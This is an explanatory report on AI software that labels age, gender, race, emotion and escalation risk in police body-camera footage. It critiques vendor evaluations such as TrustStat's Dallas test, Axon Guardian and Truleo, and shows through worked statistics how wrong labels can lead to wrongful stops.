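It would not remove an error that persists for the same face. NIST also used 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina had taken between 2001 and 2023, mostly with the same pose and camera. The algorithms' mean errors for Kalina ranged from 3 to almost 11 years, and the first six that NIST tested nearly always overestimated his age. Some people look older than they are. Apparent age may be more useful than true age for a search based on a witness's guess, but it is a poor basis for deciding who is a child.

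### From posed faces to street video

Nearly all of this evidence comes from clear pictures of faces, and most of the subjects were looking at the camera.

| Test | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Photographs of officials from government websites |
| Howard and colleagues | Volunteers in an indoor test facility; mugshots |
| Khan and Fu | Cropped faces, rotated and resized so that the eyes were level |
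| Hanaoka and colleagues | Visa photos, mugshots, immigration-office photos and border webcam photos |
| Elobaid | People who recorded videos of themselves for research |

The border photos come closest to street conditions because heads are more often turned away from the camera and contrast is lower. They show people from the same population as the application photos, so differences in error between the two sets mostly reflect picture quality. Yoti's mean error rose from 3.3 years on the application photos to 4.3 on the border photos, and another vendor, Jumio, went from 3.4 to 5.6. Unlike a body camera, which records whoever is in front of it, the border webcam was there to photograph the traveller's face.

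A body camera also records far smaller faces. At 16 pixels per degree, as in the earlier example, a person's pupils are about 12 pixels apart at 5 metres and about 36 pixels apart at 1.6 metres. NIST now breaks down age errors by the number of pixels between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. However, NIST measures the effect with mugshots, which have none of a body camera's motion blur.

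None of these error rates can simply be applied to body-camera footage. Age and skin tone labels are likely to lose the most accuracy, because they depend on fine detail and lighting. The effect on gender labels is harder to predict. Software that analyzes the whole body can use hair, clothes and build when the face is unclear. This may correct some labels, but it will also mislabel people who dress unconventionally.

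### Why Microsoft stopped selling gender and age labels

Microsoft withdrew labels for gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair, makeup and emotion from its face-analysis service. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*.

The company's main stated reason was that open access to such predictions could lead to misuse, exposing people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It also raised scientific objections to emotion labels. It gave no error rates for gender or age labels and did not say they were too inaccurate to sell. Greater accuracy would not prevent misuse, since a shop that wants to turn away older customers can do so more effectively with a better age estimate.

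Microsoft kept the labels for some accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. It also kept the detection of glasses, head position and blur available to everyone.

The withdrawal covered one service, and general-purpose models have since made the same labels easy to get. Microsoft's own Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, returned a gender and an age every time in Elobaid's image tests, though many of the answers were wrong.

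### Witness descriptions and bias audits

Police have a serious argument for demographic labels, because witnesses describe people by sex, race and approximate age, and officers already search on that basis without software. Someone can evade a search for a red hoodie by taking it off, but their apparent race and sex stay the same. The usual objection about validity is also weaker here, because both the label and the witness's description record how a person appears.

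The software's race label may still differ from a witness's description, because the software is trained to reproduce the labels of annotators, who may see race differently from the witness. Khan and Fu's results suggest that this gap is widest for people who don't resemble a stereotype. Filtering by race also places more of the burden of a search on some racial groups than on others.

Suppose 1,000 people appear in footage near a crime scene, and 100 of them look to the witness like members of the group described. A filter that finds 90% of those 100 and wrongly returns 5% of the other 900 produces 90 + 45 = 135 people. The investigator has far fewer people to review, but at least 134 of the 135 are not the suspect, and members of the described group are 18 times as likely as anyone else to appear in the results. If the witness is right about the suspect's group 80% of the time, the results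 include the suspect only about 73% of the time.

An investigator can get much of the benefit of a race filter without one, by searching on time, place and clothing and then comparing each person in the stills with the witness's full description. The investigator's judgement of race has the same faults as the annotators', but it applies only to a few dozen people they are already examining and leaves no race label on everyone else in the archive. The argument for a race filter is strongest when the clothing is unknown and the footage is too long to review, but that is also when the filter's errors are hardest to notice.

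The other argument, that nobody can find bias without knowing who belongs to which group, is correct. Gender Shades needed skin types and genders to find the errors on dark-skinned women, and Mustafa and Husain could not check their police-video system for such gaps without labels. Two of the Russian vendors gave the same reason for having race labels in their software.

An audit for bias needs labels for its test subjects, but they can supply these themselves, so the audit doesn't require a product that labels strangers. Software labels can also make bias look smaller than it is. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of one group and 2% of another, equally large group, and an auditor sorts people with software that gets their race wrong 15% of the time. Because each measured group then includes some people from the other, the auditor finds error rates of 8.8% and 3.2%, a gap of 5.6 percentage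 points instead of the real 8.

Howard and colleagues found a related problem in simulations. When skin lightness caused errors in face recognition but the measurements were noisy, the analysis could wrongly identify race as the cause. An audit can avoid both problems by using volunteers who state their own race and gender, and by measuring skin tone with a meter where it matters. A police department can then switch off the labels in the search tool and still have the tool audited.

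## Software that reads emotion, demeanour and danger

Some body-camera software scores how people behave or feel. It might rate an officer as respectful or a civilian as cooperative, or warn that an argument is about to become a fight. These labels are harder to check than labels for gender or age, because people can hide their anger, and danger depends on what someone does next.

### How TrustStat scores an encounter

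Most software that reviews body-camera footage works from a transcript. The Policing Project points out that TrustStat, made by the US company Polis Solutions, also analyses facial expressions and body movements. Dolly and colleagues describe how TrustStat processes the picture, sound and words separately before combining them.

Neural networks look for expressions such as smiles and frowns on any face the camera captures. Other networks detect actions such as handcuffing, walking away or holding a weapon. Polis builds these action detectors on request. TrustStat does not use facial recognition.

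The software picks out voices in the audio and scores their tone for emotions such as anger and happiness, and for signs of pain or excitement. It also transcribes the speech and groups the words by speaker. It then classes each turn in the conversation as a question, statement or command and scores how positive or negative it is.

The transcript also supplies up to 24 language markers. Greetings, apologies, thanks, formal titles and the absence of swearing count towards an officer's score for respect. The number of questions the officer asks counts towards "participation", which measures whether the civilian got a say. Two more scores cover neutrality and trust. Together the four scores measure procedural justice, which rests on the theory that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when the process seems fair.

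It is hard to tell who is speaking when several people talk or traffic is loud. If the software attributes a civilian's swearing to the officer, the officer's respect score falls. Dolly and colleagues say the other sources of data can make up for such mistakes, but they don't say how often the mistakes happen.

A log-linear model combines the three sources. In its usual form, such a model gives each possible label a probability proportional to

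exp(a + b₁ · face + b₂ · voice + b₃ · words)

Here a and the b values are learned in training. Suppose the voice score has a weight of 0.7 for the label "disrespectful". Each one-point rise in that score roughly doubles the odds of the label, because e^0.7 is about 2. Someone who shouts over traffic could get the label unless a friendly face or polite words offset the voice. Dolly and colleagues don't publish TrustStat's weights, so nobody outside the project can tell how much a frown affects the label.

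TrustStat also rates the civilian's respect, disrespect and cooperation. Polis trained the final classifiers on judgements by academics and current or former police officers, so a civilian's score reflects what those groups consider respectful. The annotation form lists "compliant/followed orders/did not resist" under respect. By that standard, a deaf man who doesn't follow an order because he can't hear it is less respectful than a man who obeys it. The form also includes a question about whether the civilian "felt victimized" by the officer, which annotators could only guess from the recording.

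Polis says it wanted to avoid "mind-reading" and measure only what a camera can see and hear. But Dolly and colleagues also say that the software uses facial expressions to analyse "the nature and intensity of emotions". A system can accurately measure what is seen and heard and still misjudge emotions.

### The Dallas evaluation

The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, funded the project with $836,000. The National Policing Institute, a research organisation, compared TrustStat with human raters. The evaluation was not fully independent of Polis, which built the software, because Polis received part of the grant and four of the report's ten listed authors worked there, including both co-founders.

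Dallas police supplied 100 recordings that Polis had not used for training. The researchers chose ten to cover low, medium and high levels of procedural justice. The ten included a family dispute, a hit-and-run and a report of stolen licence plates.

The selection rules removed most of the conditions that make body-camera footage hard to analyse. The researchers excluded:

- use of force, violence and serious injury
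- traffic stops
- poor light, bad weather and noisy surroundings
- heavy accents and languages other than English
- scenes with too many officers or civilians

They looked for high-resolution recordings made outdoors in daytime, with clear voices and a visible face. Some exclusions were justified because they protected the raters and the people filmed, but the results still don't measure how TrustStat performs on footage of a struggle at night.

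According to Dolly and colleagues, 66 people rated the videos: 30 community members, 13 police supervisors, and 23 faculty members and graduate students. The raters watched each video once, then again while scoring statements about the officer from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

TrustStat used a different scale, on which its ten raw scores ran from −0.02 to 0.26. The researchers therefore stretched them to fit the range of the human scores. A standard way to do this is

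y = L + (U − L) · (x + 0.02) / 0.28

where x is the raw score, and L and U are the lowest and highest human scores. The software's lowest-rated video automatically gets the lowest human score, and its highest-rated video gets the highest. If TrustStat had given every officer double the raw score, the stretched scores would have come out exactly the same. The comparison therefore could not show whether the software's own scale was too harsh or too lenient.

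After this adjustment, TrustStat's median score was 89.49, while the medians of the three human groups ranged from 90.5 to 93.0. No difference among the human groups, or between any of them and the software, was statistically significant. Dolly and colleagues conclude that TrustStat "produced equivalent judgments of procedural justice".

### Why the result does not establish equivalence

The main test, called Kruskal–Wallis, pools all the scores, ranks them from lowest to highest, and checks whether one group's scores tend to rank higher than another's. It ignores which video each score belongs to. In this invented example, people and software disagree completely about which officers behaved well:

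| | Video A | Video B | Video C | Video D | Video E | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 75 | 90 | 105 | 120 | 90 |
| Software | 120 | 105 | 90 | 75 | 60 | 90 |

The test statistic is

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) · Σ(Rᵢ² / nᵢ) − 3(N + 1)

where N is the total number of scores, nᵢ is the number in group i and Rᵢ is the sum of that group's ranks. Both groups have five scores and a rank total of 27.5, so H is exactly 0, the value for no difference at all.

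TrustStat did much better. Dolly and colleagues plotted the average scores for each video, and the software's scores were close to the human groups' scores on most of them. But they don't report a correlation or a typical error per video, which a police department would need before using the scores to judge individual officers.

The sample also included only ten TrustStat scores, too few for the lack of a significant difference to mean much. If scores vary between videos with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of ten has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the test could easily miss a 10-point bias. To establish equivalence, the researchers would have had to set an acceptable difference beforehand, say 5 points, then show that the real difference was smaller.

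The evaluation provides even less evidence about the facial analysis, because the researchers compared only TrustStat's combined scores and did not test it without the facial component. Mustafa and Husain did run that kind of test on their police-video system, by removing its audio component.

The camera's position makes this gap worse. A body camera faces away from the officer wearing it, so TrustStat normally can't see the face of the person it is scoring. It can see the civilian's face, but the human raters never scored the civilian's respect or cooperation, so the scores that probably depend most on facial expression went untested. The raters did answer questions about whether the civilian seemed drunk, mentally unwell, injured, extremely emotional or in conflict with someone else.

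### Two people in distress

TrustStat and the human raters disagreed most about videos six and seven. In both, a civilian who appeared to be in mental distress said little or nothing to the officers. (A table in the same report describes the person in video six as intoxicated.)

TrustStat scored participation in video six at 17.2. Community members averaged 11.3, and the other two groups each averaged 11.5. Participation has three statements, each scored from 1 to 7, so the human average is about 3.8 per statement, just below "neither agree nor disagree". The software's score is 5.7 per statement, close to "agree".

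Dolly and colleagues suggest that TrustStat may be more sensitive than people to signs of involvement, or that people discount those signs because of the officer's tone. A simpler explanation is that TrustStat counts questions towards participation even when an officer keeps asking them of someone who can't answer, while a person watching would notice that nobody replied.

Two videos are too few to show how often this happens. But police often deal with people in distress, and a supervisor who relied on the software could praise an officer for a conversation that never took place. The researchers also acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't ask the civilians in any of the ten videos how the officer had treated them.

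### What a face reveals about a feeling

The best-known scientific case against reading emotions from faces is a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They write that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile", and they say the same of inferring anger from a scowl or sadness from a frown. *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, from the Association for Psychological Science, which published the review, quotes the passage.

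Barrett told The Times that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry (*Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions*, 2019). *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* puts the figure at about 35% for people in urban cultures. The higher figure includes partial scowls, which may explain some of the difference. At either rate, software that recognised every scowl would miss most angry people.

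Software that treats scowling as a sign of anger would also flag people who scowl for other reasons, such as bright sunlight or concentration. Suppose a department's cameras record 1,000 people, 100 of them angry. If 30 of the angry people and 45 (5%) of the other 900 scowl, the software flags 75 people, of whom only 30 are angry. Better cameras would not help, because the software in this example already identifies every scowl correctly.

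Other psychologists think this argument is too narrow. In *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal in 2019, Alan Cowen and colleagues describe how researchers had spent 50 years studying six basic emotions and their supposed standard faces. They propose a much richer map of emotions and expressions. On this view, faces may still carry information about feelings even though the link between anger and scowling is weak.

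*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) provides evidence for this view. Researchers collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos from people in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements had largely the same meaning in all three regions, though many expressions were subtler in Japan. The average reaction to a video predicted the average feeling it produced "with remarkable accuracy". Cowen founded Hume AI, which sells emotion-reading software, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but the dataset is unusually large.

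The averaging matters because each video had about 20 reactions, and combining them cancels much of the variation between people. If nine-tenths of the variation in facial scores came from individual differences and one-tenth from the video, the correlation between a single face's score and the video's true effect would be √0.1, or about 0.32. For the average of 20 faces, it would be √(1 / (1 + 9/20)), or about 0.83. The same research found large differences between individuals, and police software must work from one person's face.

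The two sides therefore disagree more about theory than about police use. It may be possible for a film studio to learn from faces how an audience feels about a scene, but not for an officer to learn from a man's face whether he is angry.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Anger was not among them, although actors are trained to make feelings visible. People's judgments of the emotion in a photograph also depended on whether they knew the scenario.

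Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, asked 163 people to talk about emotional events in their lives and recorded 35,410 facial actions. They studied 22 positive emotions, five of which, including admiration, had no specific facial action. Another nine did not significantly involve smiling, so a smile detector could help identify eight at most. Interest, for example, was associated with turning the head, which a police camera might record as looking away.

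People also control what their faces show. *From seeing to showing* (2026), a review of the small number of brain studies on the subject, reports that people sometimes, for social reasons, show an expression that contradicts their feelings. A police stop gives them strong reasons to do so. A frightened driver may smile to seem friendly, and an angry one may keep a blank face to avoid trouble.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, describe the link between feelings and expressions as weak and variable. Much emotion research misses this problem because it uses posed expressions. Dawel and colleagues argue that researchers have confused how well viewers judge someone's real feelings with how viewers respond to a face's appearance. Software trained and tested on posed scowls may have learned to recognise only the pose. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement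 about emotions when it withdrew its emotion labels.

Software might still be able to read emotion by combining several sources. Words and tone add information, and people use context too. But such a system needs testing against what the people in the footage felt, for instance by interviewing them soon afterwards.

### Racial differences in emotion scores

In 2018, the information-systems researcher Lauren Rhue tested two commercial emotion classifiers on 400 portraits of professional basketball players. The portraits were easy to compare because the players were all men of similar age and fitness, in similar clothing, looking at the camera. On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players. Microsoft's software rated them three times as contemptuous.

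The Black players might have smiled less, so Rhue compared players with similar smiles. Face++ still rated Black players angrier. For example, it gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, almost the same smile score, about 48 out of 100, but rated Collison's expression 27% angry and Hayward's 0.13%. The gap in Microsoft's ratings was largest for ambiguous expressions and disappeared as smiles widened.

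Rhue's test measured differences in scores rather than accuracy, because she did not know how the players felt. Even so, mood does not easily explain a 27-point gap between two men with nearly identical smiles. The pattern is also worrying for policing, because officers often see faces that are neither clearly friendly nor clearly hostile.

Both products have changed since 2018, and later research has examined other systems. In 2020, Xu and colleagues found that adding altered copies of existing photographs to the training data made expression classifiers more accurate but did not by itself remove the bias between demographic groups. *Ask Me Again Differently* reports a related problem, a link between darker skin and negative traits. Neither study tested a police product.

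Automatic transcription can also introduce a racial gap in accuracy. Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech-recognition systems in 2020 and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but any remaining gap would affect every score that depends on a person's words.

TrustStat's developers trained its facial networks on datasets with a range of ethnicities and lighting conditions. Its language models use standard American English, and Dolly and colleagues say the software evaluates local expressions from that perspective. They do not report accuracy by race. Ten videos would be far too few to measure it, and excluding heavy accents removed some of the speakers the software was most likely to misunderstand.

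### Axon Guardian

TrustStat reviews encounters afterwards, but Axon wants to warn police during them. Its Guardian safety alerts, announced with the Body 5 in October 2026, are designed for body cameras and in-car cameras. One feature, Escalation Detection, looks for potential conflicts while an Axon Body 4 or Body 5 camera is recording and sends an alert to Fusus. A person then watches the livestream and decides whether the officer needs help. Axon has not announced a release date for the feature.

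Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, an undated document, describes a feature called Guardian Audio Alerts. It monitors body-camera sound and notifies a department's real-time crime centre, where staff follow live information, if a situation may be escalating. It may be the same feature as Escalation Detection, but Axon does not say so.

Staff can rate each alert with a thumbs up or down. If they do, Axon takes a short piece of the transcript, removes names and places, and uses it to create fictional examples for retraining the software. This protects privacy, and Axon says it deletes temporary copies within six hours. But the process uses no raw sound or video, so the software can learn little from it about tone, which can show whether "I'm going to kill you" is a threat or a joke between brothers.

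The feedback also leaves out the conflicts that the software misses. Suppose a department records 1,000 encounters in a day and 10 of them escalate. If the software catches 8 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, staff receive about 28 alerts. Their ratings could show that about 20 were false, but nobody would rate the two conflicts that triggered no alert. A thumbs up means only that staff found the alert helpful or appropriate, and the civilian involved doesn't get to rate it.

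Axon gives no precision, recall or false-alarm rate in its October announcement or its document on Audio Alerts. A user guide for a separate Axon product, Auto-Transcribe, gives an average transcription accuracy of 80%, rising to the high 90s when the sound is clear. Axon does not say whether Guardian uses the same transcription software. If it does, and if 80% means that four words in five are correct, a five-word sentence would be transcribed without errors only about a third of the time. A single missed word could turn a reassurance into a threat, for example if the software dropped "not" from "I'm not going to fight you".

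Human review can catch many of these errors, since a person watching live video can usually tell a joke from a threat. But it helps only when the software sends an alert and someone is free to watch. The reviewer also starts with a warning that the situation may be dangerous, which could affect how they interpret a raised voice. Measuring how much review helps would require Axon to publish how many false alerts reviewers dismiss and how many they act on.

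Axon says its independent ethics council helps it develop new technology responsibly, but the October announcement does not mention any council review of Guardian. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council evaluates a limited number of early-stage products each year.

### Acts and motives

Guardian also includes Approach Alert, which warns an officer when the door of a stopped vehicle opens. The alert can be wrong, but anyone can check it by replaying the video. Axon similarly describes Axon Vision as recognising "observable activity", such as a physical altercation. Escalation Detection, by contrast, has to judge what the people involved are likely to do next.

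A single moment in a police encounter can support several labels, which need increasingly strong evidence:

| Label | What could settle whether it is correct |
|---|---|
| The car door opened | The video |
| The man raised his voice | The sound recording |
| He ignored an order | The recording, plus evidence that he heard and understood it |
| He was angry | His own account, and even that may be unreliable |
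| He was about to attack | What he did next, if nobody intervened |

Even strong models struggled to recognise a drawn weapon in EgoPolice, and in the dark a phone in a moving hand can look much like a gun. Researchers can measure and reduce errors in detecting acts because they can agree on what happened. But when annotators agree on a person's motive, it may be only because they share an assumption.

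A label's wording can blur the distinction between what a person did and why. "Walked away from the officer" describes an act, while "uncooperative" explains it. The man may have thought the conversation was over, or he may have been going to fetch his identification. If the software reported only the act and left the explanation to a human, a supervisor could check the report. The EU similarly bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

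Predictions of danger have the advantage that events can prove them right or wrong, but a live alert can change the outcome it predicts. If backup arrives and nothing happens, the extra officers may have prevented a fight, or there may have been no fight to prevent. If a fight does break out, their arrival may have caused it.

A department could avoid this problem by running the software for a few months and recording every alert without showing any to officers or dispatchers. It would then compare the alerts with what happened in those encounters. Reviewers who had not seen the alerts would also have to check a random sample of the encounters the software did not flag, to look for any conflicts it missed.

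## What police use the labels for, and what follows from a wrong one

The harm from a wrong label depends on how police act on it. Investigators use attribute labels to look for suspects and missing people, and a false positive can send an officer to the wrong person. Supervisors use related software, which can analyze the same recordings, to review their officers. A mistake there is more likely to waste a reviewer's time or unfairly mark an officer's record.

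### Finding suspects and missing people

The main argument for attribute search is that it saves time. If 10,000 people appear in an archive, looking at one still of each for ten seconds takes nearly 28 hours. Looking through the stills takes about 40 minutes if software first narrows the group to 244.

Campus police at California State University, Northridge, reported a success with IBM's software, which they ran on the university's fixed cameras, not on body cameras. Captain Scott VanScoy told Type Investigations that detectives had filtered the footage and quickly found two suspects in a sexual assault. They also worked out where the two had been earlier that evening, so they knew the story before the interviews. VanScoy said the software saves police "a ton of time".

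VanScoy told the story when asked about searches by clothing colour, hair colour and skin tone. It doesn't separate the effect of each filter, so it isn't evidence that skin tone helped. It also doesn't include the number of hours saved or how many wrong people the software returned. But conditions were good for this kind of search, because the detectives were searching one campus on one evening.

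Police and vendors also hope that searches will clear innocent people. Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, told MIT Technology Review he hoped that Track was "exonerating people as much as we're helping police find the bad guys", but he named no such case. The idea is sound because a search for an alibi starts with a known person, a place and a time, so few people will match, and a clear face or a name spoken on the recording can settle whether the person was there. The search helps the defence only if someone runs it before the department deletes the footage.

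Police can tolerate more false positives when searching for a missing child than when searching for a suspect, because an officer can start by asking the child's name. In a robbery investigation, a wrong match could lead police to handcuff an innocent person.

### One suspect among 10,000 people

Suppose 10,000 people appear in a city's recordings, and 200 of them, including the suspect, are wearing a dark hoodie, jeans and a backpack. If the software recognises each attribute 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it finds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the people who fit, or about 146. If it also wrongly returns 1% of the other 9,800, that adds 98 people, and the investigator gets about 244 in total.

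The chance that any one of them is the suspect is

r³ / (F · r³ + q · (N − F)) = 0.729 / 243.8 ≈ 0.3%

Here r is the recall for each attribute, F is the number of people who fit the description, N is the number of people on video and q is the false-positive rate. There is also a 27% chance that the suspect isn't among the 244.

Perfect labels would return exactly the 200 people who fit the description, and each would have a 0.5% chance of being the suspect, compared with 0.3% when the labels contain errors. The description is the main limit on this search, because 199 innocent people also fit it.

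The balance changes when the description is unusual or the investigator searches less footage:

| Search | People on video | Fit the description | Returned by software | Chance that one result is the suspect | Chance with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common clothes, whole archive | 10,000 | 200 | 244 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Unusual clothes, whole archive | 10,000 | 5 | 104 | 0.7% | 20% |
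| Common clothes, one street for one hour | 300 | 6 | 7 | 10% | 17% |

When only five people fit a description, they are hard to find among about 100 false positives, so the software's accuracy matters far more than it does for a common description. Narrowing the search to one street and one hour helps with both rare and common descriptions, provided the suspect was there.

Clare Garvie, then a fellow at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, told Type Investigations that this kind of software carries an even higher risk of false matches than facial recognition, because clothing colour and height are not unique to one person. Software that labels both correctly could therefore still match the wrong person.

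### From a match to a stop

A former NYPD technologist told Type Investigations that after a search, the operator passes the results to a detective, who looks for possible suspects in police databases and shows the material to a witness.

These checks may be weaker than they sound, because they can confirm the software's label without showing that the person is guilty. A detective who compares a still with the description will usually find that it fits, because the software chose the still for fitting it. A witness who remembers a hoodie better than a face may likewise pick out the wrong man, because the software chose him for wearing one.

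People also tend to trust computers too much, which is called automation bias. The R Street Institute warns that this bias can lead investigators to treat an AI-generated lead as the whole case. The risk is probably greater on patrol, where an officer may hear that the software found a match but not that it also returned 243 other people.

The officer's power to detain the person depends on how strong the suspicion is. New York has four levels of police encounter, and civilians are free to leave a "low level" encounter but not a stop, according to *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (Denerstein, 2026). Mylan Denerstein, the NYPD's court-appointed monitor, sent the study to a federal judge.

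| Level | What the officer may do | What the officer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approach someone and ask for information | An objective, credible reason |
| 2 | Ask accusatory questions, while the person remains free to leave | A founded suspicion of crime |
| 3 | Stop and detain the person | Reasonable suspicion that this particular person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime |
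| 4 | Make an arrest or issue a summons | Probable cause |

Reasonable suspicion must rest on facts that the officer can state. To frisk someone, the officer must also reasonably believe that the person is armed and dangerous.

Courts don't set a percentage for reasonable suspicion, but a 0.3% chance that someone is the suspect is very unlikely to be enough. A match on common clothes might at most justify asking the person a question. The match is much stronger evidence if the officer sees the person a block from the robbery two minutes later, or if the backpack has an unusual pattern that the victim described, because few innocent people would fit in either case.

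A conversation at level 1 or 2 can turn into a detention without the officer recording it as one. In the monitor's audit for the second quarter of 2025, 27% of NYPD stops lacked the required report. Supervisors also often miss unlawful stops that are reported. In the same quarter, they judged 2% of reported stops unlawful, while the monitor's team found 9% unlawful.

Once an officer has stopped someone, a wrong match can also lead to a search. In New York, officers recorded that civilians agreed to about 82% of documented requests for consent searches in 2023. If a search turns up something illegal, the person may face a charge unrelated to the original crime.

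### What the defence can find out

Jerome Greco, a digital forensics lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, described to Type Investigations how a software search could go unmentioned in a case. In his example, police enter a vague description, such as a young Black male in a hoodie, and the software finds a man walking a few blocks from the crime. Officers find an excuse to stop him. Afterwards, one of them says the man matches a description from the earlier incident.

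The officer's statement is true, but a defence lawyer reading it could not tell that software was involved. The lawyer would therefore not know to ask what the investigator searched for, what score counted as a match or how many other people the software returned. If it returned 243 others, that fact could greatly weaken the prosecution's case.

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a wrongful stop or arrest to an attribute search. The NYPD said it knew of no arrest or prosecution in which video analytics had been a factor. Steelberg told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that several ongoing cases included video evidence from Track, but he could not name them. The lack of known wrongful stops or arrests is weak evidence that these searches are safe, because the person stopped may never learn that a search led police to them.

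Facial recognition provides an analogy, because some of its failures have become public:

- CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.
- The R Street Institute cites a Tennessee woman who spent five months in jail over frauds in North Dakota, although she had never been there.
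- Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes an innocent 38-year-old whose arrest also cost him $45,000. Payne links such cases to poor investigation as well as faulty use of the software.

Face matches differ from label searches in two ways. A face match can point to one named person, which makes it more persuasive than a list of 244 strangers. It is also easier to check, because an investigator can compare the two faces and may notice that they belong to different people. An investigator who looks again at a man in a dark hoodie can confirm what he is wearing, but not whether he is the suspect.

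### Reviewing officers with Truleo

Truleo, a Chicago company, transcribes body-camera audio and scores each interaction for professionalism. Officers usually score well if they stay polite, give clear directions and explain their decisions. Undark (2024) reports that supervisors can also choose behaviour to flag, such as interrupting civilians, swearing, using force or muting the camera. The software cost one department around $50,000 a year.

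Truleo's *Recognizing Police Professionalism* says that the company converts video to text before analysing it, "reducing bias", and automatically redacts personal information. The scoring software therefore can't detect skin colour from the video, but dialect may still affect its scores, as may transcription errors, which are more common for some groups of speakers. Because the software doesn't label race, a department would have to compare the scores with its own records of civilians' race to check for such bias.

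The best published test of Truleo is a randomised trial in two Arizona police departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, in *Criminology & Public Policy*, reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned officers to work with or without Truleo for six months, then compared professionalism scores, uses of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations.

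Officers with Truleo were more likely to receive high professionalism ratings in both departments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two departments, but that result was sensitive to corrections for the number of comparisons. Such corrections matter because testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. With six independent outcomes and no real effect on any, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 26%.

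The force result is still more interesting than the professionalism scores, because police record force separately from Truleo. Truleo generates the professionalism scores itself, so officers could raise them by learning which phrases score well. The trial tested whether officers changed their behaviour, not whether Truleo scores encounters with Black and white civilians equally accurately.

A second trial covered 220 police officers in Aurora, Colorado, and 180 deputies in Richland County, South Carolina. According to a promotional account from Stirm Group, unprofessional behaviour fell by nearly 60% in Aurora and professional behaviour rose by 82% in Richland County. These percentages are given without the underlying counts, so they could reflect small numbers of incidents, since a fall from five to two is a 60% reduction.

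Researchers at Vanderbilt and New York University examined the company's policies and safeguards in *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation. They think such software could improve police oversight, but they recommend independent tests of its claimed benefits, democratic approval before police use it, and continuing public input.

### What the New York transcripts showed

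The study that Denerstein submitted in April 2026 also used transcripts, but to answer a narrower question. Rob Voigt, Nicholas Camp and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, the University of Michigan and Stanford asked whether software could find stops that NYPD officers had recorded as low-level encounters.

They used 2,858 encounters that retired judges or members of the monitor's team had already reviewed. Their best models weighted each word or short phrase by how strongly it indicated a stop. "Put your hands" and "business card" indicated a stop, as did "nothing on me", which probably came from civilians. The researchers could read these weights to see what the models had learned. Users usually can't do this with commercial products, and Camp is among the academics wary of relying on them, according to Scientific American's *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos Offers a Data-Driven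 Approach*.

Voigt and colleagues tested the models on balanced sets, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate properly documented stops from low-level encounters | 91.0% |
| Find undocumented stops among encounters recorded as low-level | 72.9% |
| Separate stops from low-level encounters in all the data | 81.7% |
| Separate unlawful stops from lawful ones | 71.6% |

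The models did worse on the cases an auditor most needs to find. In documented stops, officers more often gave "the reason" for the stop or told people whether they were "free to go". Those phrases were not among the top signs of an undocumented stop.

Balanced sets also make the task look easier than it is. Only 18.4% of the stops that the judges reviewed were unlawful. If the model is right about 71.6% of lawful stops and the same share of unlawful ones, only about 36% of the stops it flags will be unlawful. Its flags are accurate enough to help choose which recordings to watch, but not to justify disciplining an officer.

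Auditing the encounters that the model scores highest would roughly double the rate at which reviewers find undocumented stops. In a sample of 1,156 encounters recorded as level 2, the monitor's team found 216 undocumented stops, or 18.7%. Among the 300 encounters that the model scored highest, the share was 36.3%.

The researchers' projection for the whole department is less convincing. The model was right about every encounter at the very top of its ranking, which they describe as roughly the top 3%. They apply that share to about 183,000 low-level recordings a month and expect 5,490 very likely undocumented stops. But that top group contained only seven stops, which are 3% of the 216 undocumented stops and 0.6% of the 1,156 encounters. Using 0.6% would give about 1,100 recordings a month, and seven cases are too few to support even that figure with much confidence.

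Some stops leave little trace in a transcript. For example, several officers can surround someone so that the person doesn't feel free to leave, even though no one says they have to stay. Voigt and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some random audits, which are also needed to estimate how common undocumented stops are.

### How the study handled race

Voigt and colleagues took race from existing records and the reviewers' coding, rather than using software to infer it from the video. They counted an encounter with several civilians as Black if any of them was recorded as Black, as Hispanic if any was Hispanic and none was Black, and otherwise as white or other.

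The models rated low-level encounters with Black and Hispanic civilians as 5 to 11 percentage points more likely to be stops than those with white and other civilians, both before and after adjusting for gender, borough and local crime.

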